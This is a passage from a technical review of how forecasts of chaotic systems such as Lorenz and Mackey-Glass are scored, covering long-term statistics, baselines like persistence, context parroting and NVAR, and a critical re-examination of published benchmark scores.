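The valid prediction time also depends on how the researcher combines the runs. Suppose that each forecast is either still perfect or completely lost, with a squared error of 2σ². If the researcher pools the squared errors of all runs at each moment, the NRMSE reaches 0.5 when one run in eight has failed. If the researcher averages the NRMSEs of the separate runs, the average reaches 0.5 when about one in three has failed. The median valid prediction time is the moment when half have failed. Papers often call any of these three times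 the valid prediction time.

### Long-term statistics

A forecast that has lost track of the true state can still move like the real system. To test whether it does, researchers let the trained model run freely for a long time, discard the beginning, and compare the rest with a long true series. Durstewitz and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 to 10,000 steps, because a short stretch contains too little information about the attractor.

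**Distribution of states.** The most common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Divide the space of states into boxes, and let pₖ and qₖ be the fractions of time that the true series and the forecast spend in box k. Then

D = Σ pₖ·ln(pₖ/qₖ)

D is zero when the fractions match. A crude example uses one box for each side of the Lorenz attractor. The true system spends half its time on each side. A forecast that spends 90% of its time on one side has D = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. A forecast that never leaves one side has an infinite divergence, so in practice researchers have to smooth the fractions.

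The example also shows that the score depends heavily on the choice of boxes. With only two, a forecast that jumped back and forth between two fixed points would score a perfect zero. With too many, most are empty. Durstewitz and colleagues warn that arbitrary settings make scores from different studies hard to compare. An alternative, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the forecast's states would have to move, on average, to reproduce the true distribution. It needs no boxes, and a slight shift of the whole attractor changes it only slightly.

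**Power spectrum.** The Hellinger distance compares how the two series divide their movement among frequencies. With both spectra, f and g, scaled to a total of 1, it is

H = √(1 − ∫ √(f·g) dω)

where ω is the frequency. It runs from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no frequencies in common. Raw spectra are jagged, so researchers smooth them first, and the amount of smoothing affects the score.

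A model should pass tests on both measures, because some errors affect only one of them. Shuffling a true Lorenz series into random order destroys its dynamics but leaves the distribution of states unchanged, so the divergence is zero. If the phase of each frequency component is randomised instead, the power spectrum stays the same even though the attractor loses its two-winged shape.

**Lyapunov exponents and dimension.** Jaeger and Haas ran their trained network twice from nearly identical states, the same check for chaos that Gilpin applies to the equations. Averaged over 100 trials, the outputs separated at a rate of 0.0058, against 0.0059 for the true series. The Lyapunov spectrum lists the growth rates in all directions. For Lorenz these are 0.906, 0 and −14.57, and the Kaplan-Yorke formula gives a dimension of 2 + 0.906/14.57, or 2.06. A model could match the largest rate and still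 pull trajectories towards its attractor too slowly. For example, if its third rate were −5, its dimension would be 2.18.

One can also estimate the dimension from the series alone. The correlation dimension describes how the number of pairs of states closer together than a distance r grows with r. If doubling a small r quadruples the number of pairs, the dimension is 2. The count has to exclude pairs that are close only because one state immediately follows the other.

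*Good and bad predictions* applies both measures to two Lorenz forecasts by networks of the same type. The good forecast has a correlation dimension of 1.992 and a λ of 0.851, fairly close to the true values. The bad forecast has a dimension of 0.007, so it has practically stopped at a point, but its estimated λ is still 0.420. A system at rest at a stable point cannot be chaotic, so the positive estimate probably reflects the motion before the forecast settled, or a weakness of the method. A positive λ from a short series is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned chaotic motion.

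### When the measures disagree

Running the exact Lorenz equations from an unrelated starting state gives perfect long-term statistics but useless forecasts, with an NRMSE of about 1.41. Conversely, a network can follow the true series for several Lyapunov times, which is an excellent valid prediction time, and still have very poor long-term statistics because it then settles at a fixed point.

Real models can also rank differently on point error and long-term statistics. On a simulated turbulent flow, Zhang and Gilpin found that the pretrained model DynaMix had a mean absolute error of 0.505 over 50 steps, compared with 0.382 for another model, Moirai. But DynaMix matched the distribution of states more closely, with a divergence of 0.005 compared with 0.030 for Moirai. On measurements from electronic circuits, DynaMix was worse than Moirai by both measures, so there is no fixed trade-off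 between the two abilities.

Good long-term statistics do not prove that a model has learned the rule either. Context parroting copies what followed the most similar past stretch. Its forecast eventually repeats, so its true λ is zero. But Zhang and Gilpin found that, given 2,000 past values, it reproduced the power spectra of chaotic systems better than DynaMix did. A long piece of the real series has nearly the right spectrum. The λ estimated from the copied values can also be positive.

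Durstewitz and colleagues, some of whom developed DynaMix, count such periodic forecasts as failures to reconstruct the system, even when they look good. The perturbation test that Jaeger and Haas used can show whether a model is copying or has learned the chaotic rule. After a tiny change to the latest values, a copying method will usually find the same match and produce exactly the same forecast, whereas a model that has learned the rule will produce a forecast that gradually diverges from its original one.

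### Whether point errors lose their meaning

Durstewitz and colleagues argue that measures such as MSE "become meaningless" after some finite time on a chaotic system. Because of sensitive dependence, even a correct model eventually makes large point errors if its starting state is slightly wrong, so by then a large error is not evidence that the model is wrong. They would instead judge models by long-term statistics, which they say are often what people want to know. A doctor assessing a treatment, for example, may care more about a patient's long-term course than about how the patient feels on a particular day.

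The argument is sound for anyone who wants a model that behaves like the system, but "meaningless" is a little too strong. At long horizons, the mean still minimizes the expected squared error, so it is the right forecast for someone whose loss is proportional to that error. The error becomes a problem when researchers use it to decide which model has learned the dynamics.

The argument also gives no reason to drop point errors before the forecast fails. Someone scheduling power stations for tomorrow evening needs to know the demand at that hour, so a model that gets the distribution of demand right but the hour of the peak wrong would be no use. The same goes for a controller choosing its next action. Durstewitz and colleagues accept that some users want only short-term forecasts, but reply that models trained to reproduce a system's dynamics are at least as accurate over short horizons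 as most others. That may be a good reason to choose such a model, but they had to use a point error to measure that accuracy.

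## Choosing baselines that can expose an easy task

A baseline is a simple method that a researcher runs on the same task for comparison. If repeating the last value gives an NRMSE of 0.045, a forecaster with an NRMSE of 0.05 is less accurate than that baseline. For Lorenz and Mackey-Glass, useful baselines range from one-line rules to a regression that nearly reproduces the Lorenz equations.

### Repeating the last value

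Persistence forecasts that the series will stay where it is. Its error depends only on the autocorrelation ρ, the correlation between values one horizon apart. The repeated values have the same mean and spread as the true series, so their expected squared error is 2(1 − ρ)σ², as for any such forecast. This gives

NRMSE = √(2(1 − ρ))

Shrinking the last value's deviation from the mean by the factor ρ lowers this to √(1 − ρ²).

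| ρ at the horizon | NRMSE of persistence | NRMSE after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 0.87 |

Finely sampled series have a one-step autocorrelation ρ very close to 1, so persistence has a small one-step error. The Lorenz variable x typically changes at about 43 units per time unit and has a standard deviation of 7.9, which gives persistence an NRMSE of about 0.05 at a sampling interval of 0.01 and about 0.27 at an interval of 0.05. A network with a one-step NRMSE of 0.01 is about 5 times as accurate as persistence at the shorter interval and about 27 times as accurate at the longer one.

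Persistence is a poor baseline at longer horizons. For a sine wave with a period of 50 time units, close to that of Mackey-Glass at τ = 17, persistence has an NRMSE of 0.13 at a horizon of 1 time unit, 0.74 at 6 and 1.7 at 84. The mean forecast, with an NRMSE of 1, is harder to beat in Jaeger's 84-step test.

Other naive rules repeat the last cycle or extend the recent trend. Extending a trend suits sales figures but works badly on a bounded attractor. In his 2023 comparison, Gilpin found that baselines with a drift term did especially badly because they fitted a small slope to the training data, so their forecasts left the attractor in a straight line. He explains the weak results of exponential smoothing the same way. A paper that compares its network only with exponential smoothing has therefore chosen a baseline that is easy to beat.

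### Linear autoregression

Shrinking the last value towards the mean is the simplest linear autoregression, with one past value as input. With two past values, a linear rule can forecast a sine wave perfectly at any horizon:

x(t + 1) = 2cos(ω)·x(t) − x(t − 1)

Here ω is the angle the wave advances per step. Predicting a sum of m sine waves requires 2m past values. The Mackey-Glass series at τ = 17 has fairly sharp spectral peaks, so a linear regression on a few dozen past values may forecast it well for a while without representing the production curve. Gilpin found that linear models, ARIMA and Fourier regression did comparatively well among the classical methods because they can represent oscillations.

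A free-running linear model's forecast can die away to the mean, grow without limit or repeat a fixed mixture of waves, but it can't be chaotic. If a neural network's forecast is hardly better than a linear model's at the chosen horizon, the task barely tests nonlinear forecasting.

### Copying from the past

Nearest-neighbour methods look for past moments that resemble the present one. Zhang and Gilpin proposed the crudest version, context parroting, as a baseline for pretrained forecasting models. They had noticed that Chronos, a transformer that sorts values into bins and treats the bins like words, often forecast chaotic series by copying. Their algorithm does this explicitly:

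1. Take the last D values of the context as a query.
2. Compare the query with every earlier stretch of D values, except those ending within the last D values of the context, and compute the Euclidean distance to each.
3. Choose the stretch with the smallest distance.
4. Copy everything that followed it, up to the end of the context.
5. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied piece.

Zhang and Gilpin tested it on 135 chaotic systems, sampled at 30 points per Lyapunov time. Each method received 512 points of one variable (about 17 Lyapunov times) and had to forecast the next 300 (10 Lyapunov times). They repeated this for every variable and for 20 random starting points per system.

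Parroting had a lower average error than Chronos, its variant Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix, and its forecasts matched the distribution of states better. Parroting's valid prediction time was 2.15 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos, which needed about a million times as much computation.

The test put DynaMix at a disadvantage because it supplied one variable at a time, and DynaMix is designed to use several together. Parroting did worse than Chronos when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos then continues the local trend, which works better than copying when the past contains no close match.

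The sampling rate also matters. Parroting lasted 4.70 Lyapunov times at 10 points per Lyapunov time but only 1.41 at 50, although the ranking of the methods barely changed. This is probably because 512 points of context cover 51 Lyapunov times at the coarse rate and only 10 at the fine one, so the coarse context contains more of the attractor to copy from.

More context improves parroting's forecast at a rate that depends on the attractor's dimension. If L points are scattered over an attractor of dimension d, the typical distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour scales as L^(−1/d). Parroting's one-step error is on average proportional to that distance, so it shrinks at the same rate. Zhang and Gilpin estimated this rate for each system and found that its rank correlation with 1/d was about 0.85.

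Halving parroting's error takes about 4 times as much context for Lorenz, with d about 2.06, and about 12 times as much for Mackey-Glass at τ = 30, with d about 3.6. Ten times as much context cuts the Lorenz error by a factor of 3, which extends the prediction by only 1.1 Lyapunov times. A method that learns the rule can gain much more accuracy from the same data. Parroting is therefore hard to beat for a model that sees a short context without training, but easy to beat for a network trained on a long noise-free series.

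According to Zhang and Gilpin, a pretrained model that cannot beat parroting has arguably not learned the underlying physics. Beating parroting doesn't prove that a model has learned the physics, since it could do so by averaging several matches instead of copying one. Zhang and Gilpin also warn that copying can earn misleadingly good scores on both point errors and long-term statistics, and they recommend testing for abilities that copying cannot provide, such as inferring a hidden parameter.

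### The dispute over periodic forecasts

Durstewitz and colleagues reject copying because it ends in nearly periodic motion. Two of them gave an example in an earlier paper, *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025), where they had Chronos and their own model, DynaMix, continue a Lorenz series. They estimated λ as 0.02 for the Chronos forecast and 0.96 for the DynaMix forecast, compared with 0.87 for the true series. The spectrum of the Chronos forecast had narrow peaks, while the true spectrum was broad.

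Zhang and Gilpin accept that parroting produces periodic forecasts, but reply that the λ estimated from those forecasts approaches the correct value as the context gets longer.

Much of the disagreement comes from the length of the repeated piece. Chronos can use at most 512 past values, so a 10,000-step forecast that copies from them must repeat itself at least 19 times. When Zhang and Gilpin compared power spectra, they gave the parroting method 2,000 past values and analysed the last 5,000 points of the forecast. A copied piece can be nearly 2,000 points long, and one that long repeats only two or three times in those 5,000 points. They also used Welch's method, which averages the spectra of shorter segments and so blurs narrow peaks.

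Their own long forecasts give each side some support. Using 512 points of context and forecasts longer than 316 Lyapunov times, they correlated each method's estimates of fractal dimension and λ with the true values across systems. Parroting did better than DynaMix on fractal dimension (0.72 against 0.52) but worse on λ (0.34 against 0.47).

A later paper puts copying and chaos into one formula. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix step by step until they reached a rule they call DynaBase:

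next state = c′ + α·(present state − c)

Here c is the past state nearest to the present one, and c′ is the state that followed it. The number α sets how the gap between the forecast and the record changes. At α = 0 the gap vanishes, so the forecast lands on a recorded state. If the states are delay embeddings, the rule is then context parroting. At α = 1 the gap stays the same until the nearest state changes. Above 1 the gap grows, and the forecast is chaotic if it also stays bounded.

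Hemmer and colleagues prove that at α = 0 every forecast ends in a cycle after finitely many steps. Searching again at every step doesn't help, because once a forecast lands on a recorded state, that state is its nearest neighbour. Older methods avoid this by combining several neighbours. Simplex projection takes their weighted average, and the local approximation of Farmer and Sidorowich fits a linear rule to them. Both can produce states that are not in the record, so the next search can lead somewhere new.

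They then fitted the rule to 54 chaotic systems in two ways. Minimising the one-step error mostly gave an α below 1, which favours cycles. Matching the long-run distribution of states gave a median α of about 1.01, and the resulting λ had a correlation of 0.90 with the true values, compared with 0.18 for the one-step fit. However, the one-step fit had lower point errors at moderately long horizons. Copying can therefore do well on the error that Zhang and Gilpin mainly measured while poorly reproducing the behaviour that Durstewitz and colleagues care about.

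DynaMix has about 10,000 parameters, yet its developers could reduce it to a rule that follows the recorded past almost as closely as parroting, with comparable or better results. The best α was also nearly the same for every system, so most of the differences between the reconstructed systems must come from the context. Parroting is a fair baseline for forecasts of up to ten Lyapunov times, and every pretrained model should be compared with it. A claim that a model has reconstructed a chaotic system needs evidence that the model's forecasts do not settle into a cycle.

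### Why NVAR suits the Lorenz system

Nonlinear vector autoregression (NVAR) is linear regression on past values and their products. *Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the Lorenz system, using x, y and z at the present step and the one before as inputs. These 6 values, their 21 squares and pairwise products, and a constant make 28 terms. The regression predicts the change in each variable over the next step, with a small penalty on large weights. Each of the three variables has its own 28 weights, so the model has 84 in total.

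Gauthier and colleagues trained a nonlinear vector autoregression (NVAR) on 400 points from the Lorenz system at intervals of 0.025, which cover about nine Lyapunov times or 13 circuits of the attractor. Training took less than 10 milliseconds on one processor core. The free-running forecast had an NRMSE of 0.0024 over the first Lyapunov time and stayed close to the true series for about five Lyapunov times. They call this performance comparable to that of an optimised reservoir computer with hundreds or thousands of units. NVAR needs only two points to start, whereas, they say, a conventional reservoir can need 1,000 to 100,000 to forget its initial state.

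The Lorenz equations explain much of this success. Their only nonlinear terms are the products xz and xy. One Euler step of length h is

x(t + h) ≈ x + h·10(y − x)

y(t + h) ≈ y + h·(28x − y − xz)

z(t + h) ≈ z + h·(xy − 8z/3)

Every term on the right is among NVAR's 28, so the regression could reproduce Euler's method exactly with the right weights. It can do better by also using the previous state, as the two-step Adams-Bashforth method does. That method multiplies the present rate of change by 1.5, subtracts half the previous rate, and multiplies the result by h. Both rates contain only terms from the same list, so the regression could reproduce this method too. Halving the step cuts the accumulated error of Adams-Bashforth about fourfold, compared with twofold for Euler's method.

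Gauthier and colleagues found, however, that NVAR doesn't simply reproduce the Lorenz equations, since it puts substantial weight on many terms that the equations lack. The equations give the rate of change at an instant, while NVAR learns the total change over 0.025 time units, during which the variables affect each other repeatedly.

Gilpin gives the same explanation for NVAR's strong results across his collection, in which most systems have mainly quadratic nonlinearities. *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* goes further, stating that all traditional chaotic systems use integer exponents, with the sine function in the Thomas system as a notable exception. That claim is too broad, but the usual test systems are biased towards integer exponents, which favours polynomial methods.

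NVAR is therefore the baseline to beat on noise-free Lorenz data with all three variables visible. A large network that cannot outperform NVAR, which has 84 weights, has gained nothing from its size. But NVAR's score is weak evidence that it would do well on a system of unknown form.

### When the right terms are missing

NVAR can forecast well even when its terms don't exactly match those in the system's equations. Gauthier and colleagues also forecast an electronic circuit whose equations contain a hyperbolic sine, which no finite polynomial matches exactly. With 62 linear and cubic terms, the NRMSE was 0.0045, about twice the NRMSE for Lorenz. They chose odd powers because they had noticed the attractor's symmetry, so the choice relied on some knowledge of the system.

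*Catch-22s of reservoir computing* (2022) applies NVAR to a harder task, predicting which of three magnets a swinging pendulum will come to rest over. With polynomial terms, forecasts from the vast majority of starting states diverged to infinity. Raising the degree to five helped only near the resting points, even though the model then had 6,188 polynomial terms built from 12 inputs (two positions and two velocities at three times). Changing the penalty on large weights over ten orders of magnitude made no significant difference. Once the regression received the exact force terms from the pendulum's equations, it predicted all three outcomes accurately after training on a single trajectory, but supplying those terms requires already knowing most of the equation.

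Mackey-Glass lies between these two cases. Its nonlinear term is the fraction x/(1 + x¹⁰), where x is the value a time τ earlier. Over the values that the τ = 17 series takes, a least-squares quadratic differs from this humped curve by up to 14% of the curve's range, so the default NVAR has no such advantage. Higher powers fit better, and a polynomial did well in the early comparisons of forecasts 6 time units ahead.

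The shape of the curve also suggests why Lapedes and Farber's polynomial diverged when it forecast from its own outputs. At x = 2 the true production term is almost zero, but the fitted quadratic gives −2.7, so a forecast that strays slightly out of range can be pushed further out.

The delay also increases the number of terms. At one value per time unit, an NVAR that takes every value back to t − 17 has 18 inputs, which give 190 terms up to degree two and about 13 million up to degree ten. Choosing a few well-spaced inputs avoids this but adds another setting to tune.

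The same task becomes trivial with the right term. In Jaeger's recipe, before he thins out and rescales the series, each value is exactly 0.99 times the last one plus 0.02 times the delayed fraction, so a regression on those two quantities would recover both weights to rounding error. Methods that try to recover the equation itself, such as SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), also depend on having the right terms. SINDy regresses the rates of change on a library of candidate terms and keeps as few as possible. Any library with pairwise products contains all seven terms of the Lorenz equations. Few general-purpose libraries would contain a delayed fraction with a tenth power, so readers should ask whether a researcher who included one did so because the equation was already known.

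One remedy is to change the test system. *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (2024) includes a Lorenz variant with a non-polynomial rule to test how well polynomial methods perform on it. Simple methods, both tuned and untuned, still significantly outperformed complex ones on low-dimensional chaos in its comparisons, although the ranking depended heavily on the set-up.

NVAR's fixed window of past values is a separate weakness. In *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed*, Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023) studied random symbol sequences in which the distant past still affects the next symbol. Even with reasonably long windows, NVAR's error probability was at least about 60% above the lowest possible. Lorenz and Mackey-Glass would not reveal this problem, because a short window is enough for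 Lorenz and a window as long as the delay is enough for Mackey-Glass.

### A test of quantum models against tuned networks

Papers often introduce new kinds of forecaster with an impressive plot but no comparison with a strong competitor. One example is variational quantum models, which pass data through a quantum circuit whose settings an ordinary computer tunes to reduce the error. Fellner, Kreplin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs. classical*, note that earlier work had mostly tested such models one step ahead, where a straight-line continuation is often a good forecast.

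Fellner and colleagues compared five quantum models with three small conventional networks: a feedforward network, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM. The data came from Mackey-Glass, Lorenz and the Hénon map, a two-variable system that evolves in discrete steps. They tested the models on each system at three horizons (one step, about half a Lyapunov time and about a full one) and three input lengths (4, 8 and 16 values), for 27 tasks in total. All the longer forecasts were direct. For most models, they searched nine combinations of settings, ran each from ten random initialisations, and chose the combination with the lowest median error on validation data. They simulated the quantum circuits without hardware noise, so real devices would probably do worse.

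The LSTM and the simple recurrent network had the best average ranks. At a forecast horizon of one full Lyapunov time, the conventional networks were clearly ahead. The two best quantum models both had ordinary trainable layers around the quantum circuit, and those layers may have done much of the learning. The two models that came last, a quantum recurrent network and a quantum LSTM, were designed specifically for sequences.

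Size explains part of the accuracy gap. The largest LSTMs had up to ten times as many adjustable weights as the best quantum models, and models of similar size had similar accuracy. When forecasting the Hénon map four steps ahead, a quantum LSTM with added ordinary layers matched the conventional LSTM with up to a tenth of the weights, but it did not do so on the other systems.

The 27 tasks also offer limited variety because they reuse the same three series of 1,000 points each. At the longest Mackey-Glass horizon, the test targets span fewer than four cycles, so a different stretch of data could easily change the ranking. The Mackey-Glass series has 44 steps per cycle and 140 per Lyapunov time, which is consistent with a delay of τ = 17 and one value per time unit. If so, even the longest input, at 16 values, was shorter than the delay.

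Fellner and colleagues describe one-step forecasting as nearly linear but report no scores for the simplest baselines, persistence and linear regression. On a sine wave with 44 steps per cycle, persistence would have a one-step NRMSE of about 0.14, and a linear rule using the last two values would have no error. The study gives good reason to doubt that these quantum models have an advantage, but it doesn't show how close linear regression would have come to the LSTM's one-step accuracy.

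## Published scores on the two systems, and how to check one

A comparison with a baseline is fair only if both methods are tested on the same task. Papers on Mackey-Glass and Lorenz often do not meet this condition and compare a new score with older ones copied from other papers. Those older scores differ by factors of thousands, largely because the tasks differ.

### Mackey-Glass scores up to 2004

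These results are now history, although new papers still quote them.

Jang's 1993 test of ANFIS used direct forecasts 6 time units ahead at τ = 17. After training on 500 examples, ANFIS had an NRMSE of 0.007 on the next 500. Jang compared this with 0.02 for a neural network, 0.04 for a sixth-degree polynomial, and 0.19 and 0.55 for two linear methods. Most of these scores, including those for the network and the polynomial, Jang took from another author. Scores published in the 1980s for the same horizon, inputs and number of examples were much better, at 0.010 for a network and 0.011 for a polynomial. With the earlier score, the polynomial's error is 1.6 times that of ANFIS instead of nearly six times.

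Jaeger's 2001 scores come from free-running forecasts 84 time units ahead. At τ = 17, his echo state network of 400 units had an NRMSE of 0.00028 after training on 3,000 steps and 0.00012 after 21,000. At τ = 30, the same network's NRMSE was 0.11 and 0.032, respectively. With the shorter training series, the longer delay raised the error about 400-fold, even though Jaeger had tuned the network's settings for τ = 30, not τ = 17.

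In 2004, Jaeger and Haas enlarged the network to 1,000 units, trained it on 3,000 steps, and tested it from 100 starting points at τ = 17. They also tried a refined method, in which they then trained the network a second time with its own one-step predictions in place of the true series, so that training was more like free running. They averaged the outputs of 20 such networks and fed the average back into all of them, which gave an NRMSE of about 0.000008.

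### What the factor of 2,400 compares

The abstract of the 2004 article reports that accuracy improved "by a factor of 2400 over previous techniques". The comparison figure is an NRMSE of 0.02, the lowest in a group of seven earlier works with errors of up to 0.06. Jaeger and Haas took these scores from the literature and did not rerun the methods.

In 2001 Jaeger had cited a better competing method, a combination of local models with an NRMSE of 0.0088. Compared with that method, the improvement is still very large, a factor of about 1,100. The method was trained on at least 10,000 points, which is arguably a reason to exclude it, but the phrase "previous techniques" sets no limit on training data.

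The basic method's score is less certain, because the article gives an NRMSE of 10^(−4.2), or 0.000063, while the supplement gives 0.000025. Against an earlier best of 0.02, these scores are improvements of about 320-fold and 800-fold, but the article reports a 700-fold improvement.

A reader can check such scores against how long the forecast stays accurate, because a small error should keep growing at the rate λ. With λ = 0.0059, an error of 0.00012 at step 84 reaches a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to show on a plot, near step 1,220. Jaeger saw deviations after about 1,200 steps in the network with that score. For the basic method of 2004, the larger of the two printed errors implies visible deviations near step 1,330 and the smaller near step 1,490. Jaeger and Haas saw them after about 1,300 steps, which slightly supports the larger error, but the factor of 700 supports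 the smaller one.

The comparison at τ = 30 probably contains an error. The best rival had an RMSE of 0.04 at 120 time units, which Jaeger and Haas convert to a log₁₀ NRMSE of −0.15, or an NRMSE of 0.71. But Jaeger had reported a variance of 0.067 for this series, which gives a standard deviation of 0.26 and an NRMSE of about 0.15 for the rival. Jaeger and Haas seem to have printed the NRMSE itself, with a minus sign, as its logarithm. With that corrected, the basic echo state network, at 0.14, roughly ties with the rival instead of being five times as accurate. The refined method, at 0.038, is four times as accurate as the rival instead of nearly nineteen.

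Jaeger and Haas attribute the jump in accuracy to memory. Most earlier methods used delay embedding with a few past values, and they argue that, because of rounding errors, those few values carry less information about the system's state than a large network's internal state does. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, since it would have to be amplified about 10¹⁴-fold to cause an error of 0.02. The older methods also differed in size, training data and the function they fitted, any of which could have limited their accuracy. Gauthier and colleagues later forecast the Lorenz system for about five Lyapunov times from only two time points, although they used all three variables.

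One of the seven earlier works used an LSTM, so going by the copied scores, the echo state network was hundreds of times more accurate than a trained recurrent network. In *NeuroBench*, Yik and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same series, and the LSTM was only slightly more accurate at τ = 17. This doesn't refute the 2004 result, because their echo state network was much smaller than the 2004 one and had to forecast much further ahead. But it does show that the old gap is weak evidence of how the two kinds of network compare in general.

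### Lorenz scores

The 2004 supplement also reports results for Lorenz. Jaeger and Haas gave networks of 500 units only the variable x, in 6,000 steps of 0.02 time units. The basic method had an NRMSE of 0.0047 at step 84, and the refined method had one of 0.000054.

These scores have the same label as the Mackey-Glass ones, but 84 Lorenz steps cover 1.68 time units, or 1.5 Lyapunov times. A small error grows 4.6-fold over that horizon, compared with 1.5- to 1.8-fold for Mackey-Glass at τ = 17. Jaeger and Haas compared the systems by how long the refined forecasts took to reach their greatest average error, which was about 12 time units for Lorenz and 1,700 for Mackey-Glass. By Jaeger and Haas's estimates of λ, these are 10.9 and 10.2 Lyapunov times, so the refined method did about equally well on both systems by this measure.

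Jaeger and Haas complained that Lorenz studies differ in training length, sampling rate, horizon, error measure and observed variables. They therefore counted how many times the true solution changed spirals before the forecast diverged from it. In the best earlier study they knew of, the forecast followed four changes, while their own refined forecasts followed seven on average. Errors grow sixfold in the roughly 2 time units between changes, so following three more changes implies roughly 200 times the accuracy.

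That inference is fragile. Over 20 forecasts inspected by eye, the number of changes ranged from 5 to 11, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A difference of 1.6 changes corresponds to an 18-fold difference in accuracy. The earlier study's four changes could have come from a hard or easy stretch of the attractor.

In *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents from Data*, Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017) let a trained reservoir run freely and calculated the system's Lyapunov exponents from the reservoir's equations. This works only if the reservoir reproduces the system's long-term behaviour, which they call the "climate". They used the Lorenz system to show that a reservoir may need its settings tuned before it can do this. If only one method in a comparison has been tuned, the other can therefore look incapable of something it could do.

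The table collects the main scores. The Lyapunov times for Mackey-Glass at τ = 17 are ranges because published values of λ differ.

| Result | System | Training data | Horizon in Lyapunov times | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang, 1993 | Mackey-Glass, τ = 17 | 500 examples | 0.03–0.04 | NRMSE 0.007 |
| Jaeger, 2001 | Mackey-Glass, τ = 17 | 3,000 steps | 0.4–0.6 | NRMSE 0.00028 |
| Jaeger, 2001 | Mackey-Glass, τ = 30 | 3,000 steps | about 0.6 | NRMSE 0.11 |
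| Jaeger and Haas, refined | Mackey-Glass, τ = 17 | 3,000 steps | 0.4–0.6 | NRMSE 0.000008 |
| Jaeger and Haas, refined | Lorenz, x only | 6,000 steps | 1.5 | NRMSE 0.000054 |
| Yik and colleagues, LSTM | Mackey-Glass, τ = 17 | 750 steps | 10–14 | sMAPE 13.37 |

Only the scores from Jaeger and from Jaeger and Haas for Mackey-Glass at τ = 17 come from nearly the same task. The two still differ in how they generated the series. Jaeger used Euler's method with a step of 0.1, while Jaeger and Haas used a delay-equation solver.

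### Recent examples

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ in forecast horizon and error measure. *Optical Echo State Network Reservoir Computing* (2025) uses a network of ten units to forecast Mackey-Glass five steps ahead at τ = 17. The median normalised squared error was 0.04 in software and 0.06 in optical hardware, equivalent to an NRMSE of 0.20 and 0.24. The small gap is evidence that the hardware works as intended.

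The scores depend on the length of a step. If a step is 1 time unit, persistence has a normalised squared error of 0.38 on a five-step forecast of a sine wave with a period of 50 time units, and both versions easily beat it. If a step is 0.1 time units, the error of persistence falls to about 0.004, which is lower than that of either version. The paper takes strong performance on this test as a sign of long-term memory, but a five-step forecast is weak evidence of that because a linear rule with two past values can forecast a sine wave perfectly.

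*Trainable dynamical masking for readout-free optical computing* (2025) reports the median of 25 forecasts at every horizon up to 500 steps, which is more informative than a single number. It compares its normalised squared errors with Jaeger's 0.00028, but that figure is an NRMSE and is comparable only after squaring, which gives 0.00000008. The paper also misprints the training length behind Jaeger's score as 300 steps. He used 3,000 and discarded the first 1,000, so 300 would have left nothing to train on. A reader who relied on the misprint would think that echo state networks need only a tenth of the data Jaeger used.

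*Centrality-Based Pruning for Efficient Echo State Networks* (2026) keeps the 84-step horizon and τ = 17 and repeats the experiment 50 times. It reports its error as RMSE, but the formula divides by the variance, which makes it an NRMSE. It assigns 10% of the data to initialisation, 80% to training and 20% to validation and testing, which adds up to 110% unless the initialisation data is part of the training data. If it is, the network would learn from 7,000 of 10,000 samples.

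The test period can also be very short. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025), an echo state network of 1,000 units trains on 20,000 Mackey-Glass points and is tested on the next 100. At one point per time unit, those 100 points cover two humps of the series.

Some papers choose the forecast horizon from the data. *Training Echo State Networks with Regularization through Dimensionality Reduction* (2016) uses the first time at which the autocorrelation of the series falls to zero. For an oscillation with a period of 50, this is about 12.5 time units. Persistence scores 1.41 at that horizon, so a model can't score well by just repeating the latest value. But a linear forecast from two past values may still be good, because zero autocorrelation only means that the latest value alone doesn't help.

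### One benchmark name, many settings

Wringe and colleagues compiled the settings of six works that use the Mackey-Glass benchmark: the two by Jaeger, one by Holzmann and Hauser, one by Roeschies and Igel, and two that set their own tasks. The series lengths include the washout.

| Work | τ | Series length | Washout | Step scored | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger | 17 | 3,000; 21,000 | 1,000 | 84 | 20 |
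| Jaeger | 30 | 3,000; 21,000 | 1,000 | 84 | 50 |
| Jaeger and Haas | not stated | 3,000 | 1,000 | 84 | 100 |
| Holzmann and Hauser | 17, 30 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 84 | 100 |
| Holzmann and Hauser | 17, 30 | 21,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 100 |
| Roeschies and Igel | 17 | 3,000 | 100 | 84 | 50 |
| Own task | not stated | 2,000 | not stated | 2,000 | 10 |
| Own task | 18 | 500 | not stated | 50–52 | not stated |

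Only four of the six give a score for step 84. If the test at step 2,000 was free-running, with one step per time unit and τ = 17, it reached 10 to 14 Lyapunov times ahead, where almost any forecast no longer follows the true series.

In the supplement to their 2004 article, Jaeger and Haas provide the most important missing detail, a τ of 17. They also report that each test began with 2,000 steps of true input and that the errors came from 100 separately generated series.

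In their supplement, Jaeger and Haas say they set the solver's absolute accuracy to 10⁻¹⁶ and used a step of 1, which they say was finer than the step the solver chose by itself. Keeping errors to 10⁻¹⁶ on this equation would require far shorter steps, so a looser tolerance must have determined the solver's step size. This hardly matters for their own test, because the training and test data came from the same solver, but it could prevent someone who tests their network on a more accurate series from reproducing an error of 0.000008.

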